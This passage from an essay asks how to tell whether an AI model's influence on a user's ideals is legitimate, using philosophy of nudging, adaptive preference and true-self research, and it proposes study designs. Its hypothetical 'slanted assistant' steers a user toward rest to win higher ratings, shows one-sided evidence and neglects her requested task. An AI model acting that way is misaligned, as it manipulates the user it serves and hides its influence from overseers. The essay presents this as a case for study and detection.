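Successful manipulation would also pass this test, because it changes the person who judges the result. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, acknowledges that the test is ambiguous when the nudge itself produces the later preference. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited coverage, prefers it and doesn't want to switch. If she would have been equally content with a more expensive plan, we can't tell from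 her contentment which one to give her. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem with life-changing decisions, since people might be happy whichever way they choose.

In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) looks for a better test. He imagines a government nudging someone to adopt a child when they would prefer to stay childless. The new parent comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes a test that requires only approval afterwards. Requiring approval both before and after would rule out this nudge, but it would also rule out everything Ingrid learned in May. Pettigrew uses a second, unhappy parent to show that it would also allow a nudge that leaves someone worse off. The figures are his and show how much each person values the two lives.

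| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood at both times, but adopting lowers the value of the life from 128 to 12. Staying childless would have left it at 120.

Pettigrew's solution comes from his 2019 book, *Choosing for Changing Selves*. As Pettigrew explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he thinks of a person as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. Whoever chooses now should choose on behalf of all of them, giving each some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent. If the present self gets three-quarters of the weight and the future self a quarter, parenthood scores:

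Happy parent: ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying childless

Unhappy parent: ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, against 120 for staying childless

The weighted test therefore rules out the nudge towards unhappy parenthood. It allows the other nudge, even though that example made the original test look too lenient. Pettigrew accepts this because he thinks governments may sometimes nudge people into changing their values, provided they know what weights those people would give their various selves.

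The method is riskier when the influence comes from an assistant rather than a government. With these figures, Ingrid's later enthusiasm is so great that the nudge passes if her future self gets more than about 3% of the weight. A government has little control over how much parents love their children, but an assistant that talks to Ingrid every day might well affect how fervently she loves her quiet life. The more fervent it made her, the more easily its influence would pass.

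Many liberals hold that people's ends are their own if they endorse those ends after reflecting on how they formed them. Pettigrew notes that someone nudged into parenthood could meet that condition, and thinks the better objection concerns who did the nudging. In his view, governments should not shape citizens' ends, and perhaps neither should any "actor with very significant power over my life". A company whose assistant advises millions of people has some such power. On this view, it would matter whether Ingrid's sister or the company had persuaded her, even if they used the same words. But sisters can manipulate people too, so the test can't depend only on who exerts the influence.

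### Wanting what is within reach

Perhaps Ingrid gave up on the second shop because she couldn't have it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive. People stop wanting what is out of reach through a process they don't notice, rather than by deliberately teaching themselves to be content with what they have.

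Suppose that in June a bank refused Ingrid a loan for a second shop. Elster thought that people with sour grapes tend to run down what they can't get, while people who adjust deliberately tend to see more good in what they can get. Sour grapes would therefore be more likely if Ingrid talked mainly about how second shops ruin people than if she talked about her free afternoons.

He also suggested checking whether a preference reverses with circumstances. Someone who prefers whichever of the city or the country she is living in is adapting, while someone who has tried both and still prefers one has probably learned something. If the bank offered Ingrid the loan in October and she turned it down, her ideal would no longer depend on the bank's refusal in June.

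An assistant could have the same effect as the bank just by calling the second shop unrealistic every time she mentioned it. To test for that, someone would have to give her an honest estimate of her chances and see whether the old hope came back.

Adaptation isn't always a fault, though. A runner who permanently injures her knee and comes to love swimming has adapted to a constraint, and nobody should try to talk her out of it. Elster's test also misses persuasion that leaves every option open. The assistant could make Ingrid prefer calm without making the second shop seem any harder to open.

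### How the change came about

The remaining approach is to examine how the ideal changed. Ingrid's new ideal is more likely to be her own if the assistant was open about what it was doing, gave her true information and left her free to refuse. The table shows two versions of her year, both ending in the same September answer.

| | Balanced assistant | Slanted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Tells her that she often sounds tired when discussing the second shop, and asks why | Turns the conversation to rest because relaxed users give it higher ratings |
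| True information | Describes bakers who were glad they expanded and others who regretted it | Describes only those who regretted it |
| Freedom to refuse | Drops the subject when asked, and finishes her loan application | Keeps raising the subject, and leaves the application half done |

This test can tell the two histories apart, which neither Ingrid's earlier nor her later approval could do. It also allows her to learn things her January self would have disliked.

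Each condition is harder to apply than it looks. Everything the slanted assistant said about those bakers could be true, so checking its facts one by one would find nothing wrong. Openness is difficult if the developers don't know that training has taught the assistant to favour rest. People can refuse an influence only if they notice it, and in the choice blindness experiments, many didn't notice that someone had reversed their answers.

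One way to deal with hidden influence is to reveal it afterwards. A reviewer could show Ingrid that her assistant had praised rest forty times and discussed expansion twice. If she then read some balanced accounts and still wanted the quieter life, that would be some evidence that the ideal is her own, though not conclusive, because she would be reading them with the values she has now. If she went back to wanting a second shop, that would also be ambiguous. Pettigrew mentions that people who learn of a nudge may do the opposite out of contrariness, so she might have changed her mind mainly because she was annoyed.

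The conditions would also be too strict if applied to all influence. A novel needn't present both sides, and friends change each other all the time without announcing it. It seems reasonable to ask more of an assistant, since it talks to Ingrid far more often than any novelist does and its developer may profit from what she comes to want.

### The appeal to a true self

Ingrid's friends might simply say that she is finally being herself. People often settle such questions by appealing to a true self, the person someone really is deep down, but research suggests that they tend to count whatever they already admire as part of that self.

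Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) told participants about people who had changed and asked whether the changes reflected those people's true selves. Participants were more likely to see the true self in changes for the better, and what they counted as better depended on their own moral values.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of these studies with 803 Americans. Participants could attribute each change to the person's true self, to a "surface self" learned from society, or to neither. On average, they chose the true self for 68% of the morally good changes and 54% of the bad ones. The pattern didn't hold for every story. When a boss changed for the worse, 59% of participants attributed the change to the boss's true self, compared with 44% when the boss improved.

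Political values made a larger difference. The table shows how strongly people agreed, on a nine-point scale, that a person's true self had emerged.

| Change in the story | Liberal participants | Conservative participants |
|---|---|---|
| Towards liberal values, such as from sexist to egalitarian | 6.11 | 5.57 |
| Towards conservative values, such as from atheist to religious | 4.89 | 6.63 |

The habit seems widespread, as *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* found it among misanthropes and in three cultures that emphasise people's ties to one another. But people disagree about which part of a person is the real self. The Oxford Uehiro Centre discusses a man named Pierpont, who had homosexual urges but disapproved of them because of his religion. Members of the public tended to locate his real self in the urges, whereas most philosophers locate a person's real self in the values he endorses.

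Strohminger, Knobe and Newman conclude in *The True Self* that the true self is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one. People decide what belongs to it based on their own values, and evidence hardly affects their judgment, since they will call someone good deep down however badly he behaves.

Ingrid's own sense of still being herself is not a much safer guide. Molouki and Bartels (2017), in *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, asked 292 people to imagine changes in 40 of their characteristics, from their honesty to their memories of commuting. People rated each change from 0 (still fully themselves) to 100 (no longer themselves in any way). Changes for the worse averaged 50, compared with 27 for improvements. Changes in moral characteristics disturbed people's sense of themselves most, unless those changes were improvements.

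In another experiment, 310 people each considered a characteristic they hoped to improve. They expected to feel less like themselves if it stayed the same (a score of 33) than if it improved (15). Among 299 people, the score for a characteristic getting worse was 72 when they had expected it to stay the same, but 40 when they had expected it to get worse.

To check whether people were simply reporting their distance from their ideal self, Molouki and Bartels asked a separate group about that distance directly. Staying the same scored 37 on this question, compared with 21 on the original one. So people distinguish being themselves from being who they would like to be, although the two sets of answers followed a similar pattern.

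All these changes were imaginary, but the results suggest how steering could feel to the person being steered. If the assistant first persuaded Ingrid that calm was an improvement, or just got her used to the idea that she would slow down, she would probably still feel like herself when it happened. An adviser that took that feeling as evidence of a real change of heart would be misled.

Outside judges have a similar problem. A colleague who admires ambition might say Ingrid has lost herself, while one who has always wanted to move to the country might say she has found herself. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) discusses evidence that observers' moral views also affect their beliefs about what a person values and whether she has shown weakness of will. Lang's adviser has to judge both of these when a user disowns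 an old ideal.

An AI judge that learned from human verdicts would probably pick up the same bias. Developers could check for it by reversing the story so that Ingrid starts out wanting calm and ends up wanting a second shop, while keeping the number of messages, the slant and the pressure the same. A judge that approved of one change and condemned the other would be reacting to the ideal itself rather than to how she came by it.

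### Separating tracking from steering

Measurements can show how an ideal changed and whether the assistant caused the change, but they can't by themselves show whether the change was legitimate. Even the balanced assistant steered Ingrid, in the sense that without the assistant she might still want a second shop, and she may be grateful that it did.

| Measurement | What it can show | What it cannot show |
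|---|---|---|
| An ideal recorded before use | How far her answer has moved, and in which direction | Why it moved |
| Questions from someone other than the assistant | Whether she gives the new answer only to the assistant | Whether the assistant led her to an answer she now gives everyone |
| A comparison group | How much the assistant changes people's ideals on average | Whether it changed Ingrid's |
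| Reports from friends | What she used to want, and what else happened to her | Which ideal is really hers |
| A retest after a break | Whether the new ideal depends on continued contact | Whether an ideal that lasts is legitimate |

The record made before she starts using the assistant should include at least two interviews a few weeks apart. Otherwise researchers can't tell a real change from the ordinary variation in people's answers. It should also cover what she dreads, what she feels obliged to do and which of her hopes she would put first, since an assistant could change her priorities without removing any of them. Interviewing her can shape a vague ideal, so the comparison group needs the same interviews.

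The later interviewer should not know whether Ingrid used the assistant or what it said to her. An interviewer who expects people to have become calmer may encourage them to say so.

A comparison group is the only item in the table that deals directly with cause, and it works best if researchers assign the assistant at random. Suppose 30% of users come to want a quieter life within nine months, compared with 18% of similar non-users. The assistant then accounts for 12 of the 30 percentage points. If it never discouraged anyone from wanting a quieter life, about 40% of the users who changed in this way did so because of it, but nobody could say whether Ingrid was one of them. The comparison would also understate the effect if users passed their new ideals on to friends in the other group.

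Friends are most useful for reporting what happened. They may remember that the bank turned Ingrid down in June, or that she was already talking about shorter working days the previous Christmas, before she had the assistant. Researchers should ask them what she said and did, and when. If researchers ask whether she seems more like her real self, the answers will mostly reflect her friends' own opinions of quiet lives.

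A month without the assistant would show whether Ingrid's ideal needs daily support. If she starts looking at empty shops again in the third week, the conversations were probably sustaining the quieter ideal. If she doesn't, the change may be her own, but it may also be a lasting effect of pressure, as Rokeach's students kept their new ranking of equality for more than a year. The break also takes away practical help, so she might want a quieter life in October just because she has to do her own accounts again.

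Adding a third group with no assistant would help researchers judge whether a change was legitimate, by separating the effect of open discussion from the effect of the slant. If 18% of people without an assistant came to want a quieter life, compared with 22% of those with the balanced assistant and 30% of those with the slanted one, open discussion would account for about 4 percentage points and the slant for another 8. Researchers would need about 470 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two assistants.
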